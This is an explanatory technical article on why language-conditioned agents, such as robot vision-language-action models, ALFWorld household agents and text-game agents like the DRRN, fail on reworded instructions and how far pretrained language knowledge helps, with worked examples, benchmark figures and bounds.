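# Reworded inputs and language-conditioned agents: why vocabulary changes cause failures and how far pretrained language knowledge helps

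## What changes when an agent's text is reworded?

Language-conditioned agents are programs that act on written or spoken instructions. They include robot-arm controllers that respond to "put the bowl on the stove", programs that play text games, and language models that do chores in simulated homes. Such an agent usually learns from a limited set of sentences, and it can fail when a user asks for the same thing in other words. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5, a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence, turns on a simulated stove in 100% of trials for "switch on the stove" but in 2% for "switch on the hot plate", although the stove and the movement needed to turn it on are the same.

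A rewording, or paraphrase, changes the words or sentence form of a text but leaves the task and the correct behaviour the same. Synonym substitution is the narrower case of replacing single words, such as "stove" with "cooktop".

### Policies, goals and rewards

At any moment the agent's world is in some state s. The agent does not have access to the whole of s. It receives an observation o that covers a part of it, for instance the contents of the one cupboard it has just opened. It then picks an action a, the world passes into a new state, and a new observation arrives. This is a partially observable Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If a text g also sets the goal, the rule by which the agent acts is a language-conditioned policy:

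π(a | o, g)

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing action a, given observation o and goal g. The rule is usually a neural network, and o often includes a few earlier observations because a single one is rarely enough.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes a setting in which observations, actions and goals are all text. The goal g is an input to the policy, and it also determines the reward R(s, a, g) that the environment gives for action a in state s. Rewording the goal changes the policy's input but not the reward.

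Developers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its network to increase the expected total

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, g) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In imitation learning the network adjusts to recorded demonstrations instead, so that the expert's action becomes more probable in each recorded situation; the simplest form goes by the name of behavioural cloning. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) uses both in ALFWorld, a household simulation played entirely in text. Its demonstrations come from the simulator's own hand-coded expert plans, about 1,000 successful runs averaging 17 actions. Its reinforcement learning pays 1.0 for a finished task and small sums for partial progress, such as 0.03 for merely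 picking something up.

A network computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, provided the network has processed enough text containing them. An encoder combines the embeddings into vectors that represent a whole sentence or passage. A pretrained encoder has learned to do this from large text collections before it is applied to the agent's task. Developers can keep it frozen, leaving its weights unchanged, or fine-tune it by updating those weights on the task.

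π0.5 belongs to a family called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. These start from a model pretrained on images and text, and they map camera images and an instruction to motor commands. Their builders hope that the pretrained part, which has met both "stove" and "hot plate" many times, will pass its tolerance of different wordings on to the robot.

### A shift in the question but not in the answer

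Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an agent had in training and the inputs it gets in use. Many such shifts change the right answer too. If someone moves the stove to the other end of the counter, the arm has to travel somewhere else. If someone asks for the oven, a different movement is correct. Rewording is a special case because the input changes and the right action does not. Let π* be a policy that acts correctly, and g′ a rewording of g. Then

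π*(a | o, g′) = π*(a | o, g) for every observation o.

An agent that can carry out g can therefore carry out g′ with the same motor skills and plan, as long as it treats the two sentences alike.

Common benchmarks give agents little practice with reworded instructions. ALFWorld builds its goals from twelve templates, two for each of six kinds of task, according to *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026). LIBERO, a collection of simulated table-top robot tasks, varies the wording even less. The released LIBERO versions of OpenVLA, an open robot policy, were fine-tuned on ten instructions, one fixed string per task, and developers test them on exactly the same strings, as *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Such a string is called the training instruction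 or the canonical instruction. Every paraphrase, even one that differs by a single word, therefore lies outside the training distribution.

### Four places where the words can change

In one ALFWorld kitchen task, a template produces the goal "clean some tomato and put it in fridge". The observations list the objects in view, such as a countertop 1, a sinkbasin 1 and a fridge 1. *Multi²* (2026) describes the agent's commands as following fixed patterns, such as "go to [location]" or "take [object] from [location]". Rewording can affect the goal, the observations, the action names, or the layout of the prompt that contains them.

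Users write the goal, and its wording varies more than that of any other part of the agent's text. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to robot instructions along two axes, one for the action and one for the object. On the object axis, "turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cooktop" or gain a word, as in "turn on the gas stove". On the action axis, a new verb gives "fire up the stove", a new sentence structure gives "go to the stove and turn it on", and an indirect request may be "could you turn on the stove?" or "the stove is still off". Combinations of the two axes bring the total to 43 types. ALFWorld-Para, a benchmark for household agents by Kim, Song and colleagues, adapts the scheme to 29 types and 6,554 instructions.

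An agent's observations change when the simulator, or other software that describes the scene, uses different words, for example "refrigerator 1" instead of "fridge 1". To test such changes, Carta and colleagues replaced nouns and colours throughout the text given to an agent in a grid of rooms, so that "red" became "vermillion" and "purple" became "violet".

Action names matter because text environments usually accept only certain commands. The ALFWorld instructions printed in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) declare any action outside the supplied list illegal, and the environment answers an invalid one with "Nothing happened". An agent that keeps producing an old command after a renaming simply stands still. Names can matter even when the agent chooses from a list and cannot produce an invalid string. The language model of Carta and colleagues scores each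 permitted action by the probability of its tokens w₁, w₂, … after the prompt p:

P(a | p) = Πⱼ P(wⱼ | p, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

The scores are then normalised to sum to one over the list. If "go forward" becomes "move ahead", every factor in the product changes, even though the agent's movement is the same.

The layout of the prompt is the least visible of the four. The same grid-world agent receives a line of possible actions, then the goal, then its last three observations and last two actions. A developer could move the goal to the end or give it another heading without changing the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) introduces the term "prompt overfitting" for the tendency of language models tuned by reinforcement learning to depend on the particular prompts they were trained on.

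In a vision-language-action model (VLA), only the instruction and the phrase around it can be reworded, because the observations are mostly images and the actions are numbers.

### One-sided rewording and consistent renaming

How hard a new word is for a text agent depends on whether the old word still appears elsewhere. A one-sided rewording changes one of the texts and leaves the old vocabulary in the others, while a consistent renaming changes the name everywhere at once. The kitchen task can be reworded in either way.

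| Version | Goal | Observation | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clean some tomato and put it in fridge | you see a fridge 1 | open fridge 1 |
| One-sided rewording of the goal | clean some tomato and put it in refrigerator | you see a fridge 1 | open fridge 1 |
| Consistent renaming | clean some tomato and put it in refrigerator | you see a refrigerator 1 | open refrigerator 1 |

When only the goal is reworded, no string in the room matches the string in the goal. The agent must know that a refrigerator is a fridge and, at the right moment, connect "refrigerator" in the goal to the particular object "fridge 1", a step called binding. Partial observability makes binding harder. Suppose the user writes "mug", the agent has found "coffee cup 1", and three cabinets are still shut. The user may have meant the coffee cup, or one of the cabinets may contain something labelled "mug". Kim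 and colleagues designed ALFWorld-Para around this kind of mismatch, changing only the goal and keeping the game, the permitted actions and the test for success the same.

Consistent renaming is much easier to handle, because an agent that only compares strings can still find the right object, even when the new names aren't synonyms. Carta and colleagues replaced "key" with "chair" and "box" with "car", and in another test they used invented words, "dax" for "key" and "xolo" for "ball". They changed the goal and the descriptions together, so "go to the xolo" still identified a specific object. But the agent loses any help from prior knowledge, such as the fact that keys open doors.

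The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let ρ be the operation that replaces old names by new ones. Robustness to one-sided rewording of the goal requires

π(a | o, ρ(g)) = π(a | o, g),

while robustness to consistent renaming requires

π(ρ(a) | ρ(o), ρ(g)) = π(a | o, g).

An agent can satisfy the second equation without having learned any synonyms, so a good result on consistent renaming is weak evidence about how it will respond to a user who says "refrigerator".

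### Equal success for equivalent texts

Equal action probabilities are a stricter demand than most users would make, since two different routes can both end with a clean tomato in the fridge. Evaluations therefore compare success rates, the percentage of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Write S(π, g) for the success rate of policy π under goal text g, and E(g) for the set of texts equivalent to g. The wanted property is

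S(π, g′) = S(π, g) for every g′ in E(g).

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues for the equation in words: rewording doesn't change the required physical behaviour, so a reliable policy should succeed about equally often. Measured success rates can still differ because of noise. When Li and colleagues ran one robot policy twice from the same 500 starting positions, the outcomes differed in 4% of episodes. Losses are in percentage points, so a fall from 100% to 2% is a loss of 98 points. A policy that ignores g altogether also satisfies the equation, so the equation describes a good agent only if different tasks still lead to different behaviour.

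Most of the difficulty lies in defining E(g). In principle, two goal texts g and g′ are equivalent if they give the same reward, R(s, a, g′) = R(s, a, g), for all states and actions. A benchmark guarantees this by replacing the sentence and keeping the old success test, but it is sometimes doubtful that a competent person would read the new sentence as the same request.

Hypernyms, words for a broader class, often make it unclear whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing. *LIBERO-Para* gives the example of rewording "put the bowl on the stove" as "place the container on the cooktop". "Cooktop" is close enough to "stove", but the benchmark's scene also has a wine bottle, which is a container too. A robot that reached for the bottle would fail the test without having misread the sentence. Plain nouns cause the same problem when they fit several objects. Watts and Cui searched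 LIBERO for single-word edits that significantly changed π0.5's success and found 23 sets of phrases. They removed eight by hand because the phrase with the lower success rate used a noun, such as "bottle" or "stand", that could fit more than one object in view. Whether two instructions are equivalent therefore depends on the scene as well as the meanings of the words. For example, "the bottle" is a fair paraphrase of "the wine bottle" when there is one bottle on the table.

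Indirect requests depend on social convention. One of the forms in ALFWorld-Para, "Is the book in the sidetable yet?", is literally a question whose answer is "no", and it counts as an order only if the listener takes it as one.

Human checks give a rough estimate of how often paraphrases are faulty, and their results disagree. Three annotators compared 328 pairs from ALFWorld-Para, and a majority accepted 324. A second review of the 39 pairs without a unanimous verdict found eight with an ambiguous referent and one that named a part instead of the whole ("tine" for "fork"). The benchmark keeps such items, including "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, to test rare but genuine synonyms.

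Li and colleagues applied a stricter criterion to robot instructions. They counted a paraphrase as equivalent only if a robot that did exactly what the training instruction says would also have done exactly what the paraphrase says. One author judged 240 paraphrases that a language model had already accepted as equivalent, and decided that 78 of them changed the task. The disagreement probably comes partly from the tasks. In one LIBERO suite, the instructions differ only in where a bowl stands, so a slightly loose spatial phrase can point to the wrong bowl. The judgments also came from a single person who knew the study's hypotheses. When Li and colleagues recomputed the performance losses from paraphrasing using only the pairs that person had accepted, every value stayed inside its original 95% interval, so faulty paraphrases do not explain the losses.

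## Why can a policy fail on words that mean the same?

An encoder turns an instruction into a vector, the policy uses that vector and the current observation to compute action probabilities, and the resulting sequence of actions completes the task or fails. Rewording the instruction can cause errors at each of these stages, and ordinary training does little to prevent them.

### One string per task

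Suppose a policy is trained on two robot tasks with the instructions "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove". The sentences differ in meaning, but they also differ in their first letter, in their length (four words against six) and in whether they contain "bowl". The policy could learn to rely on length and reach for the bowl whenever the instruction has more than five words. It would complete both tasks in training, but if a user reworded the first instruction as "go to the stove and turn it on", which has eight words, it would reach for the bowl.

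The argument holds for any number of tasks. Let g₁, …, gₙ be the training instructions, one per task, and let φ be any feature that has a different value for each of them. The value φ(gᵢ) identifies task i, so a policy with access to φ alone can match the correct policy on every training instruction:

π(a | o, φ(gᵢ)) = π*(a | o, gᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

Such a policy earns full reward in reinforcement learning and fits the demonstrations perfectly in imitation learning. φ could be meaning or spelling. Both score equally well on the training objective, so only the network's architecture, its starting weights or the optimiser can favour one over the other.

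*LIBERO* (2023), which introduced the robot benchmark of that name, compares four ways to turn instructions into vectors. Three fed the instruction to a pretrained model (BERT, GPT-2 or CLIP), and the fourth fed BERT only a label such as "Task 5", which doesn't describe the task. The four showed no statistically significant difference on the benchmark's suite of long tasks, and the paper's explanation is that the vectors serve only to distinguish the tasks. A null result on one suite can't rule out a small benefit from real sentences, but it fits the one-string argument well. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) likewise describes language in most instruction-following robot policies as primarily a task identifier. *DISC* (2026) points out that the scene itself can reveal the task, so sometimes the policy doesn't even need the identifier.

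Reinforcement learning researchers had already found this problem with images. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that rely on parts of an observation that accompany reward in training but don't affect how the environment works. In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, for example, the agent earns reward by moving right, and a timer and scoreboard in the corner advance as it does. An agent given only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

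An instruction's wording accompanies its meaning in training, and a small linear example shows why gradient descent doesn't discard the wording. Let the policy's output be a·m + b·w, where m encodes the instruction's meaning and w its wording. Both equal 1 for the training instruction, and the correct output is 1, so any pair of weights with a + b = 1 gives the correct output in training. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at a = b = ½. A paraphrase with m = 1 and w = 0 then gets an output of ½, half the correct value. Song and colleagues similarly proved that, in a one-step linear control problem, gradient descent from random weights cannot remove the irrelevant component, so a gap between training and test performance must remain.

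In their experiments, deeper and wider networks often narrowed the gap, which is more encouraging than the proof. Later papers have kept the basic account. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats that many policies fit the observed data and few capture the true mechanism, and the term "prompt overfitting" is a deliberate analogy to the 2019 work. But the proof assumes random starting weights. A pretrained language model's weights already encode a good deal about meaning, so it may favour better features than the linear example suggests.

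### Where a new word lands

Even a policy that relies on meaning needs a usable vector for each word. In an encoder trained from scratch, training adjusts a word's embedding only when the word occurs in the input. If "banner" never occurs in the training data, its embedding keeps its random starting values, so its distance from "flag" is arbitrary.

Pretraining could help, and so could subword tokens (pieces of words), since the agent may have met some of a new word's pieces elsewhere. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested the two separately in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their agent moved through a simulated 3D room and learned commands such as "Find a flag" for 80 object names. It had to lift the right one of two objects, so choosing at random would succeed half the time. The test replaced the noun with a synonym, as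 in "Find a banner".

| Encoder | Training nouns | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, learned from scratch | 91% | 58% |
| Subword tokens, learned from scratch | 89% | 57% |
| BERT's input vectors, without context | 89% | 62% |
| Full BERT, frozen, with averaged output | 93% | 77% |

Subword tokens alone did not help with synonyms, as expected when the old and new words share no pieces. They helped a little with phrases that people typed themselves, which included misspellings (66% against 61%). Most of the improvement on synonyms came from the full BERT network, which computes each token's vector from the whole sentence.

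A stronger encoder seems to help further. *TeNet* (2026) presents a system that reads a task description once and generates a small control network from it. After training on ten descriptions for each of ten robot tasks, the system had a 99% success rate on those descriptions with either BERT or LLaMA, a newer language model, as its encoder. On the most complex paraphrases, the rate fell to 82% with BERT and 89% with LLaMA. The paper attributes the difference to more stable vectors, but these figures measure task success, not distances between vectors.

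Pretraining doesn't give all equivalent texts similar internal vectors, however. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* reports cosine similarities between the vectors of prompts from a household text game. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. In three pretrained models, prompts describing different situations in the same layout had average similarities above 0.99, while prompts describing the same situation in different layouts averaged between 0.38 and 0.55. So changing the layout can change the vector much more than changing the situation does.

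### How much a small distance can cost

Closeness helps only if the policy changes little over the distance between the two vectors. To make this exact, one needs a measure of how far two sets of action probabilities differ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(π, μ) = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − μ(a)|

If one wording gives two actions the probabilities 0.90 and 0.10 and another gives them 0.80 and 0.20, the total variation is 0.10. Now let z and z′ be the vectors of the original and the reworded instruction, a distance ε apart. A policy is L-Lipschitz in the text vector if, for every observation o,

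TV(π(· | o, z), π(· | o, z′)) ≤ L‖z − z′‖ = Lε.

The constant L is a limit on steepness: a small L means that the action probabilities change slowly as the text vector moves.

From here the effect on a whole episode follows by imagining two copies of the agent, one for each wording, in identical simulators with the same random events. It is possible to coordinate their random choices so that, in any shared situation, they pick different actions with a probability equal to the total variation. As long as they have agreed so far, both copies are in the same situation, and the chance that they part at the next step is at most Lε. They therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − Lε)ᴴ. Copies that never part have the same outcome, so the success rates satisfy

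|S(π, g′) − S(π, g)| ≤ 1 − (1 − Lε)ᴴ ≤ HLε.

*COBALT* (2026), a paper on training language models to write code over several turns, uses total variation in a similar way to limit differences in expected reward.

If Lε is 0.01, the rewording has at most a 1% chance of changing the action at any one step. If the chance is exactly 1% at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The simpler expression HLε gives 50%. Over 17 steps, the average length of the ALFWorld demonstrations described earlier, the chance is about 16%. A deviation doesn't always lead to failure, since an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can usually go on to the next one, so the actual loss may be smaller than the bound.

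The bound is also hard to satisfy, because a policy must respond differently to different tasks. Suppose the instructions for two tasks have vectors a distance δ apart, and the tasks require different actions in some situation. A policy that chooses correctly with near certainty must change its probabilities almost completely over that distance, so L is at least about 1/δ and the bound HLε is at least about Hε/δ. To guarantee a loss below 10 points over 50 steps, the paraphrase would have to be 500 times closer to the training instruction than the other task's instruction is. After fine-tuning, two of the household-game agents succeeded in more than 90% of episodes in their training layout even though different situations still had similarities above 0.99, so they must have responded strongly to small differences.

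Policies that tolerate much more distant paraphrases presumably do so because their actions change little near each instruction and sharply only between instructions. A single constant L cannot describe both behaviors. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) shows how far an average can be from the extremes in a related measurement. It added small random changes to the embeddings of 100 prompts, then compared the change in the log-probability of the model's continuation with the shift in its next-token probabilities. A straight-line fit gave a ratio of about 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5.

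### A close synonym on the wrong side

A second worked example shows how a synonym can be close to the right word and still trigger the wrong behaviour. An agent has two tasks, "go to the stove" and "go to the fridge", which differ only in the noun. Each noun has an invented vector (x, y), where x reflects meaning, from heating to cooling, and y reflects a quirk of usage unrelated to the task.

Two rules are equally good in training. An agent following the meaning rule goes to the stove with probability σ(2.5(x − 2)), and an agent following the quirk rule does so with probability σ(10(y − 0.5)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

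| Word | Vector | P(stove), meaning rule | P(stove), quirk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | (4, 1) | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| fridge | (0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| cooktop (new) | (4, 0) | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The encoder correctly places "cooktop" closer to "stove" (distance 1) than to "fridge" (distance 4). But under the quirk rule, the decision boundary is the line y = 0.5, which runs between "stove" and "cooktop", so the agent confidently goes to the fridge. A boundary as far as possible from both training words would have classified "cooktop" correctly, but the agent can earn full training reward without one.

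Because the slope of σ is at most ¼, the Lipschitz constants are 2.5/4 = 0.625 for the meaning rule and 10/4 = 2.5 for the quirk rule. With ε = 1, the quirk rule's bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out, and the actual total variation is 0.987. The meaning rule's bound allows a change of up to 0.625, but the actual change is zero because the two words differ only in a direction that this rule ignores. The distance between two words is therefore a poor guide to robustness without the direction in which they differ.

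### When one mistake leads to another

One wrong action can lead an agent to make more, a problem researchers call compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this for agents that copy an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability e in situations that the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrations never went, where it may keep making mistakes until the end of the episode. The expected number of mistakes over T steps can therefore grow like T²e. With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the worst-case bound is 25 mistakes per episode, whereas a learner whose error rate stayed at 1% would average half a mistake.

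Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. They show that it can be avoided by collecting the expert's actions in situations that the learner itself reaches. Growth is then linear if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. The bound HLε is linear simply because it concerns only success or failure, and an agent can fail an episode only once.

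Rewording makes recovery harder than it is after an ordinary imitation error, because the unfamiliar sentence is there at every step. An agent that has strayed must recover in an unfamiliar situation while following an unfamiliar instruction. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this persistence on OpenVLA by giving the policy either the training instruction or one of three paraphrases, chosen at random. When each choice lasted for a whole episode, success was 27.2 points lower than with the training instruction alone. When they chose again at every step, it was 19.2 points lower. The policy can apparently sometimes recover when a bad sentence lasts for only one step. The result is also a reason not to take the 40% in the earlier calculation too literally, since that calculation assumes the risk is independent and equal at each step. If the same total risk of 0.5 falls on a single decision,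 such as which bowl to reach for, the chance of a deviation is 50%.

Theoretical work since 2010 has found that an imitator's errors can compound much faster with continuous actions than with discrete ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, report that compounding is fairly mild when the learner chooses from a discrete set, and that a suitable loss function can sometimes eliminate it. They prove that with continuous actions, a smooth deterministic imitator can end up with an error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's data, even in a physical system that damps disturbances by itself. Remedies include sufficiently varied demonstrations and policies that commit to several actions at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior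 Cloning* (2025) starts from this negative result and studies remedies of both kinds.

These theorems are about copying an expert, so they do not measure how much a paraphrase harms performance, but they do limit the use of the bound HLε. If one wording makes a deterministic controller move 1.000 centimetres and another makes it move 1.001, the total variation is 1, its maximum, although the arm does almost the same thing. The bound is informative for text agents and for the original OpenVLA, which picks one of 256 discrete values for each dimension of movement, but it is useless for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version with continuous, deterministic output. For such a controller, one would have to measure the distance between the movements and know how that difference affects the arm and the objects.

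### How fine-tuning can pull synonyms apart

If developers fine-tune the encoder along with the rest of the policy, training can also undo the closeness between synonyms that pretraining supplied. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using a two-layer linear network. The lower layer computes features, and the upper layer, the head, turns them into an output.

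Their two-dimensional illustration can be adapted to wording. The input (1, 0) represents the training instruction, and (0, 1) represents a paraphrase. The pretrained encoder has weights (1, 1), so it encodes the two as synonyms, both with the feature value 1. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 1. The correct output for both instructions is 2.

- With a frozen encoder, training raises v to 2, and both instructions produce the correct output.
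- With full fine-tuning on the training instruction alone, v and the first encoder weight rise together until each equals √2. The second encoder weight stays at 1, because the paraphrase never occurs and so produces no gradient. The outputs are √2 × √2 = 2 for the training instruction and √2 × 1 ≈ 1.41 for the paraphrase.

The synonyms had identical features before training and have different ones afterwards, although the task didn't require a distinction. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, if the pretrained features are good enough, the error on inputs outside the training directions stays above a positive limit throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model can avoid it, because the features change little when the head is already right.

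The paper tested the theory on ten image-classification datasets with shifted test data. On the shifted images, average accuracy was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for training the head alone, and 68.9% for the two-stage method. On images like those in training, full fine-tuning beat the head alone by about two points. The direct evidence for distortion is less striking. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, which is a small difference in the predicted direction. The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift, and full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely resembled the training data. It is not known whether replacing "stove" with "cooktop" counts as a large shift, and image experiments can't settle this.

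Hill and colleagues kept BERT frozen because they expected the many updates of reinforcement learning to overfit it to their template sentences. Text-game researchers have since used the term "semantic degeneration" for the loss of word relations under game rewards. The household-game measurements, however, fit the distortion theory poorly. In the smallest model, the average similarity between different layouts of the same situation was 0.376 before reinforcement learning and 0.382 after it, and the larger models changed about as little. Equivalent prompts were already far apart before training and remained so, yet the fine-tuned agents' success dropped by around 30% when some layouts changed. These figures do not refute distortion, because an average can hide changes in the few directions that a policy actually uses. But they show that an agent can overfit to its prompt without any large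 change in how its encoder arranges texts.

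## Do text-game agents need to know what words mean?

A text game describes a scene in words, and the player replies with a command such as "open window". Because the games are played entirely in text, researchers have long used them to test whether agents understand language. But an agent that plays one game thousands of times keeps seeing the same sentences, and it may come to use each one as a label for a situation. Several groups have tested whether labels are enough by removing the meaning from the text and measuring how well agents played.

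### How an agent plays Zork I

*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets learning agents play human-made text adventures. One is Zork I, in which the player starts outside a white house, finds a way in and then explores underground. The game awards up to 350 points, which serve as the agent's reward.

Letting an agent type any command makes such games hard to learn. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. Jericho can therefore supply a list of valid actions, so that the agent only has to choose from it. To make the list, Jericho fills templates such as "put … in …" with the objects present, tries each command, checks whether the game's internal record of objects has changed, and restores the saved position before the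 next attempt.

Most of the experiments below use the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), or an agent modelled on it. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, designed it with one encoder for the observation o and another for each available action a. The network combines the two vectors into a score:

Q(o, a) ≈ E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

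Q(o, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a after observing o. When the action brings a reward r and a new observation o′, training moves Q(o, a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(o′, a′). The agent chooses actions at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their Q values.

Hausknecht and colleagues reported the scores their agent gave to actions at the start of one Zork I game. In front of the house, "open mailbox" scored 15.8, ahead of "west" (13.6), "north" (12.9) and "south" (12.7). The agent's first five actions, from "open mailbox" to "open window" behind the house, earned no points. The sixth, "west", took it into the house and earned 10. The scores of the chosen actions rose at every step, from 15.8 for the first to 28.7 for the sixth. When an action earns no reward, its score should equal the next one multiplied by the discount factor γ, and the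 actual ratios lie between 0.86 and 0.90. An agent could arrive at these numbers by knowing that people can climb through open windows, or by remembering which strings came before the 10 points.

The DRRN does not play well by human standards. It averaged 32.6 points on Zork I and 10.7% of the available points across 32 games, compared with 1.8% for an agent that chose randomly from a few basic commands.

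Ji He and colleagues had already tried to distinguish understanding from memorisation by rewording a game's options. They trained the DRRN on Machine of Death, a game that shows at most nine options at a time, and then asked two people to paraphrase nearly all the options. Although 18.6% of the words in the paraphrases had not appeared in its training, the agent's average reward fell only from 11.2 to 10.5. They concluded that the network was extracting meaning and had not just memorised strings.

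The examples suggest a more modest reading. This version of the DRRN represented a text by the words it contained, ignoring their order, and four-fifths of the words in the paraphrases were familiar. "Look up" became "Turn up and look", which keeps both original words, and its score rose only from 16.6 to 17.5. The bad alternative, "Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward", became "Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead", and its score rose from −21.5 to −11.9. This large error could hardly affect the choice, because the good option was still almost 30 points ahead. Two simpler networks that played much worse also lost little or nothing under the paraphrases.

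### Random vectors in place of words

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) ran a more drastic test in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*. They passed each observation and each action through a hash function, which converts a string into an integer, and used the integer as the seed for a random vector. The same string always produced the same vector, but changing a single word produced an unrelated one. Training left these vectors fixed and updated only the part of the network that computes Q.

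A second variant kept the actions' wording but reduced every observation to the name of the current location, such as "Living Room". Yao and colleagues trained each agent on 12 Jericho games, with three runs per game, and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes.

| Game (maximum) | Ordinary DRRN | Location name only | Hashed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I (350) | 39.4 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| Detective (360) | 290 | 86.3 | 290 |
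| Deephome (300) | 57.0 | 8.5 | 58.0 |
| Pentari (70) | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 |
| Average share of maximum, 12 games | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The hashed agent scored lower than the ordinary DRRN only on Zork I. Most of the hashed agent's lead in the average comes from Pentari, and each game had only three runs, so the results give little reason to think random vectors are better. They are still good evidence that the ordinary DRRN was getting little from the meaning of its texts.

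The location-only agent sometimes scored high but could not do so reliably. On Detective, its best episode reached 350 points, but its final average was 86.3. Location names omit information the agent needs. In Zork I's living room, for example, the player must move a rug before opening the trap door beneath it, but the observation is "Living Room" both before and after the rug is moved. An agent needs to tell these two situations apart, and random labels allow this as well as descriptions do.

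Yao and colleagues normally fixed the games' random seed, so chance events repeated from one episode to the next. They also ran one trial per game with a varying seed, which made some events unpredictable, such as the appearance of a thief in Zork I, and occasionally changed the wording of an observation. The ordinary and hashed agents still performed alike, each averaging about 17% of the maximum score. The alternative wordings also occurred during training, so an agent could memorise them as extra labels.

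### Why labels are enough in a fixed game

Agents were trained and evaluated on the same game, and the valid-action list removed most of a player's need for language. According to Microsoft Research, the list has 10 to 100 actions per situation. It can also reveal facts the text leaves out. In one scene, the list included "take off watch" although the observation had not mentioned a watch. The agent's remaining task is to remember which labelled action led to points in which labelled situation.

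A simplified linear agent shows why random vectors suit this task. Let v be the vector for one observation-action pair, and let the pair's score be Q = w·v, where w is the vector of learned weights. If the score is too low by e, a training step with learning rate η adds ηev to w. This raises the pair's score by ηe(v·v) and changes the score of any other pair, with vector v′, by ηe(v·v′).

For independent random vectors with d entries, v·v′ is typically about 1/√d as large as v·v. With 400 entries, only about 5% of a correction carries over to an unrelated pair, so the agent can store many values without much interference. If an encoder gives similar texts similar vectors, v·v′ is almost as large as v·v for those texts, and a correction to one pair changes the other nearly as much.

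Placing similar texts close together is a disadvantage when a small difference in wording has large consequences. In Zork I, a player who goes underground without a lantern can die in the dark, while a player with one can explore. The two inventories differ by one item, so an encoder may give them similar representations that training then has to separate, whereas a hash separates them from the start.

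But if a user or a game's author rewords a sentence after training, the hashed agent receives a vector unrelated to anything it has learned, so its good scores are no evidence that it is robust to rewording. As argued earlier about training instructions, an agent can earn full reward by using any feature that distinguishes the tasks, and a hash does this without encoding what the words mean.

### Where similarity between texts helps

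Shunyu Yao, who led the hashing study, also worked on a follow-up, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which found a limit to what labels can do. It addressed the problem that one observation often leaves out information the agent needs. An agent about to enter the dark needs to know where the lantern is, and only an earlier observation may have mentioned it. Gu and colleagues kept the DRRN's text encoders and added a hash of both the names of the neighbouring rooms and the most recent description of every room visited.

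On six games, this agent averaged 0.36 of the maximum score, against 0.28 for the ordinary DRRN. It also used an attention mechanism and an extra training task that the ordinary DRRN lacked, so the hash may not account for the whole improvement. Only MPRC-DQN scored higher in the comparison, at 0.41. That agent retrieves relevant earlier observations and treats the choice of action as a reading-comprehension problem.

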